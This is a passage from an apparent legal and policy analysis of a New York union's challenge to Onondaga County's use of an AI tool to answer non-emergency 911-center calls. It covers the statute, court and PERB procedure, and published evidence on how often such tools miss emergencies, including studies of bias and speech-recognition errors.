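The Manhattan Institute reads the law as preventing AI from doing "almost any task currently performed by civil servants". The county could adopt that reading and argue that the legislature can't have meant something so sweeping, but New York courts set a high bar for arguments from absurdity. A temporary ban on giving employees' work to AI may be bad policy, but a legislature could rationally choose it while waiting to see how the technology affects public jobs.

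The union's reading also allows more uses of AI than the think tank suggests. A county could still use basic automation, and it could use AI to assist employees, to do work that nobody had done, or to run systems with no material effect on the public. It could probably also use AI to do a contractor's work. AI translation, for example, would take over work from Voiance's interpreters, who aren't county employees.

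The county's better argument is that the union's reading of the ban needs a limit, and the text has no obvious one. Typing a summary of a call is one of a call-taker's duties, so on the broadest reading, the ban would also cover software that writes those summaries. The union reportedly isn't challenging that use. The county could ask why the ban would cover answering a parking complaint but not summarizing a call.

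A reasonable test is whether an employee remains answerable for the call from start to finish. An employee does when software transcribes or summarizes the call, but not when the tool handles a parking complaint alone. This distinction isn't explicit in the statute, but it fits the ordinary meaning of "duty" and avoids the most extreme results.

It also leaves some difficult cases, such as the quality-assurance program. If the staff member who used to review calls now reviews only those the program flags, software may have taken over part of the duty. CSEA might prefer not to make this argument, since a court could become more sympathetic to the county if it saw how much the ban would cover.

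### Three uses of AI compared

The different meanings of "transfer" lead to different results for three ways of using AI at the center:

| What a "transfer" requires | Live transcription | Answering overflow only | Answering every ten-digit call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does any task that employees did | Possibly forbidden | Forbidden for calls employees would have reached | Forbidden |
| Employees are no longer responsible for work they handled | Allowed | Uncertain | Forbidden |
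| Employees stop doing that kind of work altogether | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on how the court defines the duty |
| Someone loses a job, hours or pay | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if nobody does |

Transcription is the easiest use of AI for the county to defend. Only the broadest reading of the law might forbid it, and even then the county can point out that call-takers still take their own notes, according to Central Current. That defense could weaken if the county told them to stop because the transcript was good enough.

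Using the tool only for overflow is a much closer case. Suppose it picks up a ten-digit call only after the call has rung for 30 seconds with every call-taker busy. The county could compare this to voicemail, because employees remain responsible for the line and the software takes only the calls they can't. Some of those callers would otherwise have hung up without speaking to anyone, so answering their calls takes no work away from employees.

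Other callers would have waited until a call-taker answered, so for them the tool does work that an employee would otherwise have done. Nobody can tell the two groups apart when the phone rings, so a court would have to judge the arrangement as a whole. The amount of overflow also depends on staffing. If the county left enough posts vacant, most routine calls could become overflow, and an exception for overflow would leave the rule with little effect. A court would probably look at whether the county was using the tool as a backup or as a substitute for staff.

 

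If the AI answers every ten-digit call, the county's position is hard to defend. The law clearly permits this only if a violation requires someone to lose a job, hours or pay, and that reading makes the separate clause on transfers nearly pointless. The requirement that employees stop doing the work altogether might help the county, because dispatchers still take escalated calls, although an escalated call about a gun, for example, was never part of the routine work in dispute.

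Sayles's plan matches this third case, but also includes routine 911 calls that call-takers pass to the tool. The county may not have carried out the plan in full. Moss's *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (2026) refers only to "certain non-emergency calls", which could mean certain subjects, lines or times of day. The center's phone settings and call records would show which. They would also show whether the county could have ten-digit calls ring at a call-taker's desk first, which would bring the tool closer to the overflow case.

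## Who can decide the dispute and what they can order

A New York public-sector union that loses work to software can sue, claiming that the employer broke a statute. It can also file an improper-practice charge with PERB, claiming that the employer moved the work without bargaining. CSEA sued, and it may also have filed a charge that isn't public yet. The Manhattan Institute points out that PERB charges generally don't become public until the board decides them, often a year or more later.

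For the same reason, nobody can be sure this is the first dispute under section 80(10), but it appears to be the first public one. The institute searched and found no earlier one as of September 2026, and CSEA's charge in Nassau County relies on bargaining law and a contract instead.

| | Court action | PERB charge |
|---|---|---|
| What the union must prove | Employees' existing duties moved to an AI system | Only unit employees did the work, and the employer gave substantially similar work to someone else without bargaining |
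| Time limit | Probably four months | Four months |
| Usual duration | Months for a first ruling, longer with appeals | Often over a year for a first ruling, and sometimes many years with appeals |
| Main remedies | A declaration or an order to stop | Return of the work, back pay or an order to bargain |

### What a court can do

Before section 80(10), the courts gave public employees little protection against outsourcing. CSEA's *Union Job Protection 101* (2019), a legal guide, describes two failed challenges under the state constitution, which requires governments to appoint civil servants on merit. In *Corwin v. Farrell* (1951), the Court of Appeals held that a county doesn't have to employ everyone who provides its services. In 1978 the court let Westchester County abolish jobs and give the work to a private security firm. Section 80(10) makes the transfer itself unlawful, which gives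 CSEA a much more direct argument.

The union could have sued in either of two forms. In an action for a declaratory judgment, a court states what the law requires and can also issue an injunction. In an Article 78 proceeding, named after part of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR), a court reviews whether a public body acted lawfully. Judges usually decide Article 78 cases on written evidence, so a first ruling can come within months. It isn't clear from press reports which form CSEA used, but a judge can convert one into the other.

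Money would be a minor part of either case. Under CPLR 7806, a court in an Article 78 proceeding can award only damages incidental to the main relief, and no one is known to have lost pay. The union's main concern is probably time, because section 80(10) expires less than 21 months after the suit began.

### PERB's test for unit work

PERB set out its test in *Niagara Frontier Transportation Authority* (1985), and the courts still use it. The board asks whether unit employees alone had done the work long enough to establish a practice, and whether the reassigned work is substantially similar. If both answers are yes, the employer has broken the Taylor Law unless the job's qualifications have changed significantly, in which case PERB weighs the employer's interests against the employees'. Without such a change, the loss of unit work is enough harm, according to NYPPL's *Duties of the position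 assigned to employees in a different negotiating unit* (2011), a post on a public employment law blog, so a union doesn't have to prove layoffs at PERB either.

Work can count as "exclusively" the unit's even if others have done a little of it. CSEA's guide describes a 1994 case in which Onondaga County had outsourced its testing for sexually transmitted diseases. A private laboratory had already been doing some of the tests, 841 in 1992 against 54,000 by county employees. PERB still treated the work as exclusive to the unit because the laboratory's share was insignificant and incidental to unrelated tests. But in *Indian River Central School District* (1987), a contractor had run a significant percentage of the bus operations, and the union lost its claim to all of them.

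PERB also looks for a "discernible boundary" around the work. For example, a union can have exclusive rights to daytime cafeteria service even if volunteers serve food after school. Under *City of Rome* (1999), those rights cover only the core parts of the work, so an employer can reassign incidental tasks.

The closest precedent to the Onondaga dispute is *City of Rochester* (1994). Rochester police officers staffed a "tele-serve" unit that took non-emergency criminal complaints by phone, and the city gave the work to civilians without bargaining with their union. PERB ruled against the city. Interns had sometimes taken the calls, but the board regarded them as police trainees, so their work didn't defeat the union's claim.

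On these precedents, CSEA would have a good case that the calls were unit work. Onondaga County has told residents that its 911 call-takers answer every police, fire and ambulance number listed as non-emergency. The county could point out that it already sends some medical calls to nurses and some mental health calls to counselors. The Appellate Division, Third Department, rejected a similar argument in *Matter of Board of Educ. of the Newburgh Enlarged City Sch. Dist.* (2025), a case about school counseling. The school district argued that its staff had never done the work exclusively, because they referred some students to outside agencies. The court upheld PERB's finding that those students needed services beyond the staff's duties.

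The Newburgh ruling also helps the union argue that the tool's work is similar to the dispatchers'. The court accepted that the outside counselors' work was substantially the same even though they offered a few extra services, some of them after school hours. By that reasoning, the tool's follow-up text messages wouldn't make its calls a different kind of work.

### Does software count as someone outside the unit?

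PERB's leading decisions concern work that went to other people, such as contractors, civilians or volunteers. Onondaga County could argue that it bought equipment and did not give the work to anyone else. The union could reply that the county pays an outside company whose product now answers the calls, and that union members have still lost the work.

CSEA's guide mentions a private-sector decision that supports the union, *O.G.S. Technologies* (2011). The National Labor Relations Board held that a company had to bargain before outsourcing its die-cutting, even though it wanted to use more advanced technology. Private-sector rulings don't bind PERB, and the work in that case went to another firm's employees, not to AI. The Nassau charge could therefore produce PERB's first useful answer.

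### Defenses at PERB

The county's public arguments for the tool would be a weak defense. In *Town of Smithtown* (1992), a private hauler collected scrap metal faster and more often than town employees had, but PERB held that better service didn't excuse the failure to bargain. Saving money doesn't excuse it either. An employer can act without the union's agreement if it has a "compelling need", which requires an emergency, an impasse in negotiations and a willingness to keep negotiating. A long-standing staff shortage probably isn't enough.

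The county could argue instead that it doesn't have to negotiate the decision because it is part of the county's public safety mission, but it would need evidence. In a New York City Transit Authority case published by FindLaw, the Court of Appeals rejected a public safety argument for limits on employees' second jobs. The authority hadn't relied on particular safety studies, and it had exempted bus operators while restricting train operators. The county would also have to raise the argument early. The Newburgh school district raised a public policy defense on the last day of its hearing and lost the right to use it.

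A waiver in the union's contract would be a stronger defense. CSEA lost a case against Livingston County in 1993 because it had agreed to a clause letting management decide "whether and to what extent" unit employees would do the work. A similar clause in the Onondaga contract could defeat a charge at PERB, but probably not the lawsuit, because section 80(10) doesn't depend on a duty to bargain.

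The county could also cite *City of Albany* (1980), in which PERB let a city transfer police communications and parking-ticket work to civilians without bargaining. CSEA lists it among cases where the transfer didn't harm unit employees. But the decision predates the *Niagara Frontier* test by five years, and under that test the loss of work is itself a harm.

### What PERB can order, and how long it takes

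PERB can order an employer to stop a violation, return the work and compensate employees. In a case brought by CSEA, it told the city of Rome to return certain duties to the bargaining unit, offer an employee her job back and make up her lost wages and benefits, according to NYPPL's *Unilateral transfer of unit work* (2011). PERB can also require bargaining. *New York State Unified Court System vs. New York State Public Employment* (2024) describes a dispute over the state court system's COVID-19 policies, in which a PERB administrative law judge ordered the court system, among other things, to bargain over any effects of the policies and post a notice. A 2026 appellate ruling in that dispute confirmed that an employer may have to negotiate the procedure for carrying out a decision even if it is free to make the decision itself. So even if Onondaga County could choose AI by itself, it might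 have to bargain over how to introduce it.

PERB can be very slow when an employer resists. The Newburgh dispute began in 2017, when the school district kept using outside counselors after the union withdrew its consent. The case went through a hearing, an appeal to the board and two rounds in the appellate court before that court enforced PERB's order in November 2025. At that pace, a dispute over the Onondaga tool would outlast section 80(10) by about six years.

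### Objections the county could raise

Before a judge considers whether the county broke the law, the county could try to have the suit dismissed on four grounds.

**The statute does not expressly give the union a right to sue.** Section 80(10) has no enforcement procedure. In such cases, New York courts apply a three-part test from *Sheehy v. Big Flats Community Day* (1989). They ask whether the legislature passed the law to benefit people like the plaintiff, whether a private suit would promote the law's purpose, and whether the suit would fit the legislature's scheme. CSEA's members easily meet the first part and probably the second.

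The third part is harder. In *Konkur v. Utica Academy of Science Charter School* (2022), the Court of Appeals held that a teacher couldn't sue under a law that protects workers from wage kickbacks, because the legislature had provided other ways to enforce it. Section 80(10) provides no other way to enforce its ban, so the ban might be unenforceable unless employees or unions can sue. The Manhattan Institute calls the protections "self-executing" but doesn't identify a provision that lets anyone sue.

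CSEA's best reply is that an Article 78 proceeding doesn't require a separate right to sue, because it exists to let courts review whether public bodies have followed the law. Public employees have long used these proceedings to enforce the layoff rules in the rest of section 80. If CSEA filed only for a declaratory judgment, it may want the judge to treat the case as an Article 78 proceeding.

A judge would probably keep the claim under section 80(10) of the Civil Service Law and leave any complaint about bargaining to PERB. Section 205(5)(d) gives PERB exclusive jurisdiction over improper practices, which include moving unit work without bargaining. But that section is part of the Taylor Law, which is Article 14 of the Civil Service Law, and section 80 is in Article 5. The claims also differ in substance, because a county that bargained for a year and then moved the calls to AI might satisfy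 the Taylor Law and still violate section 80(10).

**The suit may be too late.** CPLR 217 sets a four-month limit for Article 78 proceedings. *Solnick v. Whalen* (1980) applies the same limit to a declaratory action if the plaintiff could have used Article 78, so CSEA should assume it has four months. The photograph with Police1's story has October 8, 2026 in its file name, which suggests that CSEA had sued by then. If it sued that day, the claim is on time as long as the tool began answering calls on or after June 8. The suit would therefore be on time if the tool started around the launch Advance Local reported in July, but late if it started in late April or May.

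The county would have a weak argument that the time limit began in June 2025, when it announced its choice of Prepared. Under *Best Payphones v. Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications* (2005), the time limit starts when a government's final decision causes an actual, concrete injury. In June 2025, employees were still answering the calls, and the ban on transferring duties didn't yet cover counties.

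If the tool started in the spring, the union could argue that each day of unlawful use is a new wrong. The Court of Appeals accepted this kind of argument in *Capruso v. Village of Kings Point* (2014), a case about a village's use of parkland. The county would reply that it made one decision with continuing effects.

The union has four months to file a charge with PERB. If the tool started on July 8, that period ended around November 8, although adding new types of calls might give the union another chance to file. A claim for lost overtime could face another deadline, since people seeking damages from a county generally have to notify it within 90 days. That rule usually doesn't apply to a suit whose main aim is to stop an unlawful practice.

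The county's weakest objection is probably that the union has no standing. A plaintiff needs an actual injury of the kind the law is meant to prevent. Under *Society of the Plastics Industry v. County of Suffolk* (1991), an organization can sue if at least one member could, the case fits its purpose, and the members don't need to take part individually. The county could argue that nobody has been injured because nobody has lost a job, and cite *New York State Association of Nurse Anesthetists v. Novello* (2004), in which an association lacked standing because its members' feared loss of work was speculative. But in Onondaga County the work has already moved, and the statute protects the duties themselves.

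The first objection is the most serious, since no court has decided who can enforce section 80(10).

### Could a judge stop the tool during the case?

It is unclear whether CSEA has asked for a preliminary injunction. Moss reports that the union wants to stop the county from using the software, which could mean an order during the case or only at the end.

To get a preliminary injunction, the union would have to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of equities favors it. The Court of Appeals restated this test in *Nobu Next Door v. Fine Arts Housing* (2005). If the tool answers the ten-digit lines alone, the wording of section 80(10) helps the union show that it will probably win, though the doubt about enforcement lowers its chances.

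The union's main problem is showing irreparable harm. Courts don't usually regard lost wages as irreparable, because an employer can repay them. The county can also return the calls to its staff by changing how it routes them. CSEA could answer that money can't replace lost duties when nobody has lost pay. It could also argue that the ban is temporary, so no later order can restore the months of protection its members miss. The harm would be harder to undo if the county left posts unfilled while the tool ran, because new call-takers need long training, but the union would need evidence that this was happening.

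Even if the tool now completes all of the center's non-emergency calls, stopping it would add only about 18 hours of staff work a day, assuming two minutes per call. That is less than one extra person on duty around the clock. The center could probably cope, but some of the extra calls would come at busy times, and some people with emergencies might wait longer.

The county can also argue that an injunction would change the current situation rather than preserve it, and that CSEA waited to bring its challenge. The union told members in a January 2026 flyer that the law already protected county employees, and the county had been discussing the tool in public since 2025. CSEA can reply that it had no transfer to challenge until the tool took real calls.

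A judge who granted an injunction would have to require the union to post security under CPLR 6312 to cover the county's losses if the order proved to be a mistake. Replacing the tool with 3.7 full-time employees at $115,000 each would cost about $35,000 a month, although the county might spend less.

A preliminary injunction seems less likely than a final order against the county, because the union's argument about the law is stronger than its evidence of urgent harm. The judge could also put the case on a fast schedule, or order the county to route calls to the ten-digit number to call-takers first and send only the overflow to the AI tool.

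### How the case could end

The effect on other governments depends on both who wins and which court rules. A trial court's decision would bind Onondaga County but no other judge. An appeal would normally go to the Appellate Division's Fourth Department, which covers much of central and western New York. Its ruling would bind trial courts in that region, and trial courts in the rest of the state until another department disagreed. Only the Court of Appeals could settle the question for the whole state.

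If the judge dismissed the suit as late, other unions could still bring similar suits by filing sooner. A ruling that unions can't enforce section 80(10) would matter far more, because it would make the ban hard to enforce against any local government. A ruling that the county hadn't transferred a duty would let other counties copy its arrangement.

A judge could declare the practice unlawful without ordering the county to stop. The county would probably comply anyway, since the union could return to court for an order. Oneida County would have the most reason to worry, because it has used Prepared's non-emergency assistant since March 10, 2026 and, like Onondaga County, is in the Fourth Department.

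**An order to stop** would require the county to return the calls to its employees. It wouldn't bind other governments, but towns and school districts with similar tools, such as chatbots that answer residents' questions, would have to ask whether their own employees used to do that work.

The judge could limit the tool to overflow from the ten-digit lines, or the county could make that change itself. This might be the most useful result for other local governments, since it would show them how to use such a tool lawfully. It would also lead to disputes over how much of the overflow comes from deliberate understaffing.

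The union could settle by dropping the suit in exchange for the county's promise to fill vacancies, guarantee a minimum number of call-takers or have a human answer first. WCPO reported that Hamilton County, Ohio, put its own tool on hold after a union objected, so a dispute like this can end without a ruling. A settlement would set no precedent, and it might not fully protect Onondaga County, because the union probably can't waive a statutory ban on behalf of every employee. An employee who disliked the deal could try to sue.

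## How well AI handles non-emergency calls

Counties that use call-answering tools have published a fair amount about how many calls the software answers but very little about how many emergencies it misses. A tool could complete most of its calls and still miss emergencies, or it could catch every emergency by transferring so many calls that staff save no time. The counties also say the tools help staff answer 911 calls faster, which needs separate evidence.

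Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals found 42 percent of 911 centers using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure covers all kinds of AI and doesn't separate centers that depend on it from those still considering it. Respondents named non-emergency calls as one of the routine tasks AI should start with.

### Calls completed without a human

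The clearest count comes from Monterey County, California, whose 911 director, Lee Ann Magoski, gave the figures in *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, published by NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency. In April 2024 the county's system received 9,635 calls and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker. She called this a 30.31 percent improvement in efficiency, but the figure is the share of calls the system resolved. Most of the others presumably went to staff, though some callers may have hung up. The system cost $1,000 a month or less, so each resolved call cost at most about 34 cents.

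Officials in Volusia County, Florida, claim a far higher rate, saying their assistant, Ava, resolved 98.5 percent of non-emergency reports, according to FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*. Aurelian, the company in the Hamilton County dispute, also uses the name Ava. The rate depends heavily on what counts as resolved, and a high one is almost guaranteed if the county leaves out the calls that Ava transfers. Staff also seem to do some of the work afterward, since FOX 35 describes them reading what Ava has collected and adding a short comment.

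Volusia's call volumes are also hard to reconcile. News 6 (2025) reported that the center receives about 1,000 non-emergency calls and 800 to 1,000 emergency calls a day, and that it had taken 72,500 calls in total since Ava started on August 1. At that daily rate, the center would have taken more than 180,000 calls by the time the story appeared in November. The 72,500 may be Ava's calls alone, or about 700 a day.

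In Lake County, Indiana, an assistant called AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, CBS News reported in October 2026. Lake County Emergency Communications reports more than 670,000 phone calls a year. AVA handled about a tenth of the calls if its 35,000 came in over six months, or about a sixth if they came in over four. But "handled" could include calls that the software answered and then passed to a human.

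The same doubt applies in Wisconsin, where Aurelian's Ava had "fielded" more than 50,000 calls in two counties, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin in What’s Expected to Be an AI*. La Crosse County adopted Ava in May 2025 and Waukesha County in January 2026. San Diego County's size could eventually make it a better test. According to GovTech, the county receives up to 400,000 non-emergency calls a year, and a voice agent from Hyper began answering them in March 2026 after a year of onboarding and testing.

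Arlington County, Virginia, is unusual because it compared its call volume before and after introducing AI. In *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, Kane found 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. That is a drop of about 17 percent if the 2022 calls were spread evenly over the year. Kane is the operations manager of the county's call center, so the county was evaluating its own project.

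Arlington's software was simpler than Onondaga's. It asked callers why they were calling, compared the answer with phrases it had collected from earlier callers, and offered to text a link to the right web page. The software probably didn't cause the whole drop, because the county had also hired a vendor to take notifications about towed cars. Staff had entered 19,318 tows in 2022, so hiring the vendor could account for more than 40 percent of the drop.

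Kane also counted 74,601 "workflow interactions" between May 2024 and February 2025, about 285 a day, and described them as redirected calls. Callers could leave the automated process at several points and wait for a call-taker, so some of those interactions may have ended with a human.

### Whether the tools catch emergencies

None of these figures measures missed emergencies. When agencies address the risk, they usually describe what the tool is supposed to do. In Clark County, Washington, CRESA's *Meet AVA* says the assistant automatically transfers anyone who describes an emergency, along with the information it has collected. Police1 reported that La Crosse County officials gave a similar assurance and added that callers can ask for a human at any point. These safeguards are sensible, but describing them doesn't show how often they work.

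Oneida County's assistant is the closest comparison because it also comes from Prepared. In WRVO's *Oneida County uses AI to enhance 911 operations* (2026), Picente, the county executive, said that his office tested the tool with words such as "fire" and "gun", and that each time it stopped the conversation and transferred the call. The test covered only obvious words, presumably spoken in a quiet room.

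Oneida County could produce much better evidence, because its employees monitor the non-emergency line and could record each emergency the tool fails to transfer. The county's announcement came out on launch day, too early for any results.

Onondaga County has relied on other centers' experience. Sayles told Central Current that none of the counties Onondaga works with that use Prepared had raised concerns. This is weak evidence, since a center may learn of a missed emergency only if it looks for one. If the tool gets a caller's meaning wrong, the caller might hang up and dial 911. The center would then record an ordinary emergency call, and nobody would connect it with the earlier mistake.

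New Orleans has limited the risk by using AI far more narrowly. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), the city's 911 agency uses a Carbyne product to screen duplicate reports of car crashes. The software can answer only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 meters of an already reported crash. It asks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give an update. Otherwise, it sends the call to a human.

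Even this tool could make a serious mistake, because a second caller might know that someone is trapped in the car or might be looking at a different crash around the corner. But the callers it answers would otherwise have waited for a human, whereas Onondaga's plan sends people to software even when a call-taker is free. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, said the agency had used the tool for about two years. He defended the tool by citing these limits rather than an error rate.

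In Seattle, where the AI only prompts human dispatchers, the fire department's medical director credited it with an increase in calls sent to a nurse line, GeekWire reported. That increase doesn't show whether those patients needed an ambulance. A city technology officer had warned the department in 2019 that AI on these calls could be biased and recommended planning to tell the public about it. Her recommendations apparently led to almost nothing, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*. Jevan Hutson, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, said he wasn't categorically against AI on 911 calls but that "the governance is not matching the stakes".

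Centers' results would be easier to compare if they all defined a completed call and a missed emergency the same way. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* mentions a working group on an AI standard, which could set those definitions.

### Faster answers for 911 callers

Onondaga County's main public reason for having the tool is to answer emergency calls faster, but none of the results above measure that. The Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon, which takes about 500,000 calls a year for 32 agencies, was testing an assistant in April 2026 with the aim of reducing waiting times, according to Norcross (2026) in *Have a non-emergency?*. Volusia County Sheriff Mike Chitwood said Ava made his staff more accurate and less busy, but he offered no measurement of either.

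The claim is plausible. Kane estimated that Arlington staff had spent three hours of each shift on fire alarms and towed cars, and staff who no longer do that work can answer other calls. The gain for 911 callers depends on how much of that time falls in busy hours.

Onondaga County could test the claim with data it already collects. Its center took an average of 9.78 seconds to answer a 911 call in 2024 (Farrell, *Workplace Reclassifications & Advancing Technological Infrastructures in 911 Operations*, 2025). Comparing that average with a later one would be a start, but changes in staffing or call volume could explain a difference. A better test would be to switch the tool off on randomly chosen days and compare 911 waiting times with and without it. The county should also look at the longest waits, which an average can hide.

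### Research on automated call-taking

Researchers have tested parts of the job more carefully than the agencies have. In *Auto311*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe what they called the first automated system for non-emergency calls. They worked with Nashville's 911 center and built the system from 11,796 recordings. It predicted what kind of incident the caller was reporting and asked for any missing details.

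Auto311 identified the type of incident with an average F-1 score of 92.54 percent on the main test. This score combines how often the system's labels were right with how many of the true cases it found. Auto311 scored 95.71 percent on minor crashes but only 83.33 percent on noise complaints. It scored 90 percent on requests to check someone's welfare, where a hidden emergency seems especially likely.

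The recordings also show why these calls are hard to sort. In 38 percent of them, the caller described more than one type of incident, and 72 percent of callers gave information the dispatcher hadn't asked for. One caller began by saying they weren't sure whether it was an emergency. A tool that chooses a category after the first sentence would misclassify many such calls.

The researchers tested Auto311 on conversations they imitated by joining pieces of recorded speech, and it categorized 94.49 percent of these conversations correctly. They didn't test it with live callers, who, unlike recordings, can react to a confusing question. Auto311 also had a function for handing urgent calls to a human, which used a list of sensitive words and some grammatical rules. The researchers didn't evaluate this function, so the study doesn't show how many emergencies Auto311 would have missed.

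In the study, Auto311 was much better than GPT-4 at extracting details from archived calls, scoring 0.93 to 0.66, but the study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Current language models are much more capable, and a modern tool would probably classify these calls better than Auto311 did.

*DispatchMAS* (2025), a study of simulated medical dispatch, cites more recent research in which language models separated emergencies from other calls with high accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure for a non-emergency line. If one call in 100 is an emergency, software that labels every call routine is 99 percent accurate and misses every emergency. A center needs to know what share of emergencies the tool catches.

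Bias could also cause AI to miss emergencies. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to assign one of five police priority levels to written 911 calls. Each of the 15 scenarios had two versions that differed only in a detail about someone's religious appearance, gender or race. The researchers ran each version repeatedly in English and Mandarin, collecting 19,800 answers.

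The models showed little bias when the call described an obvious danger, such as a hostage situation. They showed more when the seriousness was unclear, such as when a man with a backpack stood near a monument. Religious appearance had the largest effect. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin and race bias was stronger in English, so a test in one language doesn't show how biased a model is in another.

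This bias may matter most on routine lines, where calls are often ambiguous. But the study didn't test Prepared's product, and the models it did test judged finished transcripts and couldn't ask questions, whereas Onondaga's tool can. The bias also wasn't consistent, since some details made a model treat a call as more urgent and others made it treat a call as less urgent.

### Distressed callers and less common languages

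Ben Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, told Central Current that he would be "very worried" about false negatives if a bot triaged emergency calls. He said AI transcription is more likely to miss words when people are rushed, crying, or using headphones or a speakerphone. He added that some callers are uncomfortable saying exactly what is happening, and that call-takers learn to get the information from them.

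Research supports the concern about distressed speech. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls from people with Caribbean accents, cites a study in which software that recognizes emotions in speech was right 63 percent of the time in the laboratory and 45.6 percent of the time on real emergency calls. These errors would matter in Onondaga County if its tool follows Prepared's advice to transfer callers who seem distressed. Even accurate detection wouldn't show how urgent a call is, because, as *TRIDENT* observes, someone who has lost their keys can sound as upset as someone whose house is on fire.

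Accents can cause even larger errors. *TRIDENT* reports that a speech recognition model got 89 percent of words wrong in Jamaican Patois. Further training cut the error rate to 30 percent, compared with a usual rate below 5 percent for standard English. These figures may not apply to the model Prepared uses, but they show that a tool can work well for most callers and be nearly useless for a minority.

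In reply, Sayles pointed to the transfer rule for emergency words and said call-takers would remain fully trained to listen to calls themselves. That training helps with the transcription software, because a call-taker can hear a word the transcript leaves out, but it doesn't help a caller who is speaking only to the call-answering tool.

Sayles said the technology would be able to translate Ukrainian, Nepali and Burmese, the languages most common among county residents with limited English. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was skeptical that it would translate them well. AI has fewer examples of natural writing to learn from in some languages, so it may choose outdated words that callers don't understand. It also sometimes invents words. Bhatia recommended developing and evaluating translation tools with local speakers.

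Sayles's answer also may not have applied to the call-answering tool, since the county had presented translation mainly as help for call-takers. Oneida County bought both kinds of product from Prepared. Its texting system translates messages in more than 200 languages and its audio translation covers 33, but its non-emergency assistant started with only English and Spanish. If Onondaga's has the same limit, a Nepali speaker who calls a police department's ordinary number will need a quick way to reach a human with an interpreter.

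### Why rare errors matter

Suppose Onondaga County's tool takes 200,000 routine calls a year and 1 percent of them, or 2,000, are actually emergencies. If the tool misses 5 percent of those emergencies, it misses 100 a year, or about two a week. At a miss rate of 0.5 percent, it misses 10 a year.

Both percentages are assumptions, and the share of calls that hide an emergency matters as much as the tool's error rate. The only public hint of that share is an anecdote from Keenan, Aurelian's chief executive, in the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. He said that about 600 people called a non-emergency line within two hours to report a power outage, and one of them needed help because of a lifesaving medical device. The table includes that rate, about one in 600, along with two others.

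| Calls that hide an emergency | Hidden emergencies a year | Missed if the tool misses 5% | Missed if the tool misses 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600 | 333 | 17 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 in 100 | 6,000 | 300 | 30 |

The real number could be lower because a call-taker hears many of these calls first. If only the 86,697 ten-digit calls from 2024 went straight to the tool, and 1 percent were actually emergencies, the tool would miss about 43 emergencies a year at the higher error rate and about four at the lower one. Not every missed emergency ends in injury, since a fight may break up by itself or the caller may try again on 911.

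Even the worse tool would look excellent in a report to legislators, because missing 100 emergencies in 200,000 calls means that 99.95 percent of calls involved no missed emergency. A center that reviewed 200 of those calls at random would most likely find no missed emergencies.

Broader transfer rules would miss fewer emergencies but produce more false alarms. If the tool caught 99.5 percent of the 2,000 emergencies and transferred 10 percent of the harmless calls, call-takers would receive about 21,800 transfers a year, and only about one in 11 would be an emergency. They might come to expect a transferred call to be routine.

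### How often people miss emergencies

Human call-takers also miss emergencies, so a fair comparison would count only the difference between the tool's misses and theirs. If call-takers would have missed 2 percent of the 2,000 emergencies, or 40, then the tool that misses 100 misses 60 more than they would, and the tool that misses 10 misses 30 fewer.

Nobody seems to know the human rate for routine lines, partly because centers check so few calls. In Nashville, staff review only 3.32 percent of calls by hand, according to *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, some of whom had worked on Auto311, built software that checks whether human call-takers followed the center's procedures, and the center has used it on 1,701 real calls. Similar software could review every conversation that a call-answering tool completes, though it might miss some of the same errors the tool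 does, especially if it worked from the same faulty transcript.

The most comparable data on human dispatchers come from medical dispatch in Europe, where researchers compare the priority a dispatcher gave a call with what the ambulance crew found. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, a Swiss study, found that dispatchers gave too low a priority in 4.6 percent of cases and too high a priority in 78 percent. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a study of Norwegian calls, cites a Swedish study in which the priority was too low in 4.8 percent of cases.

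The similarity between these rates and the 5 percent in the example above means little. The dispatchers were deciding how urgently to respond to medical calls, in which many patients are seriously ill, whereas a call-taker on a routine line has to notice the rare caller who has an emergency. The rates may also have different denominators. In the example, the rate is the share of real emergencies that were missed, but a dispatch study can report misses as a share of all calls given a low priority.

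The Norwegian study also describes research on patients whose calls dispatchers hadn't treated as acute and who died the same day. None of the deaths was definitely preventable, but 12 percent might have been if the dispatcher had judged the call correctly. An Italian study of similar deaths found that the calls were often short and that the operators hadn't collected enough vital information. Software might do better at collecting it, because it can ask every question on its list without hurrying to the next call.

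Caution does not guarantee safety, whether a person or software handles the call. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, describes a helicopter ambulance service with an over-triage rate of 44 percent that still had an under-triage rate of 20 percent. An AI tool that transfers many calls unnecessarily could likewise fail to transfer some that need a dispatcher.

Onondaga County could compare its tool with its staff by giving both the same staged calls, with actors playing callers who whisper, cry, speak Nepali or mention a weapon only in passing. To be 95 percent confident that the tool misses fewer than 0.5 percent of such emergencies, the county would need about 600 staged calls with no misses. Finding 600 real emergencies on a line where one call in 100 involves a hidden emergency would mean reviewing about 60,000 calls. At the 11.5 minutes Nashville's reviewers spend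 on each call, that would take 11,500 hours, although listening only for emergencies would be quicker. Staged calls would take far less time, but they can test only the emergencies their writers think of.
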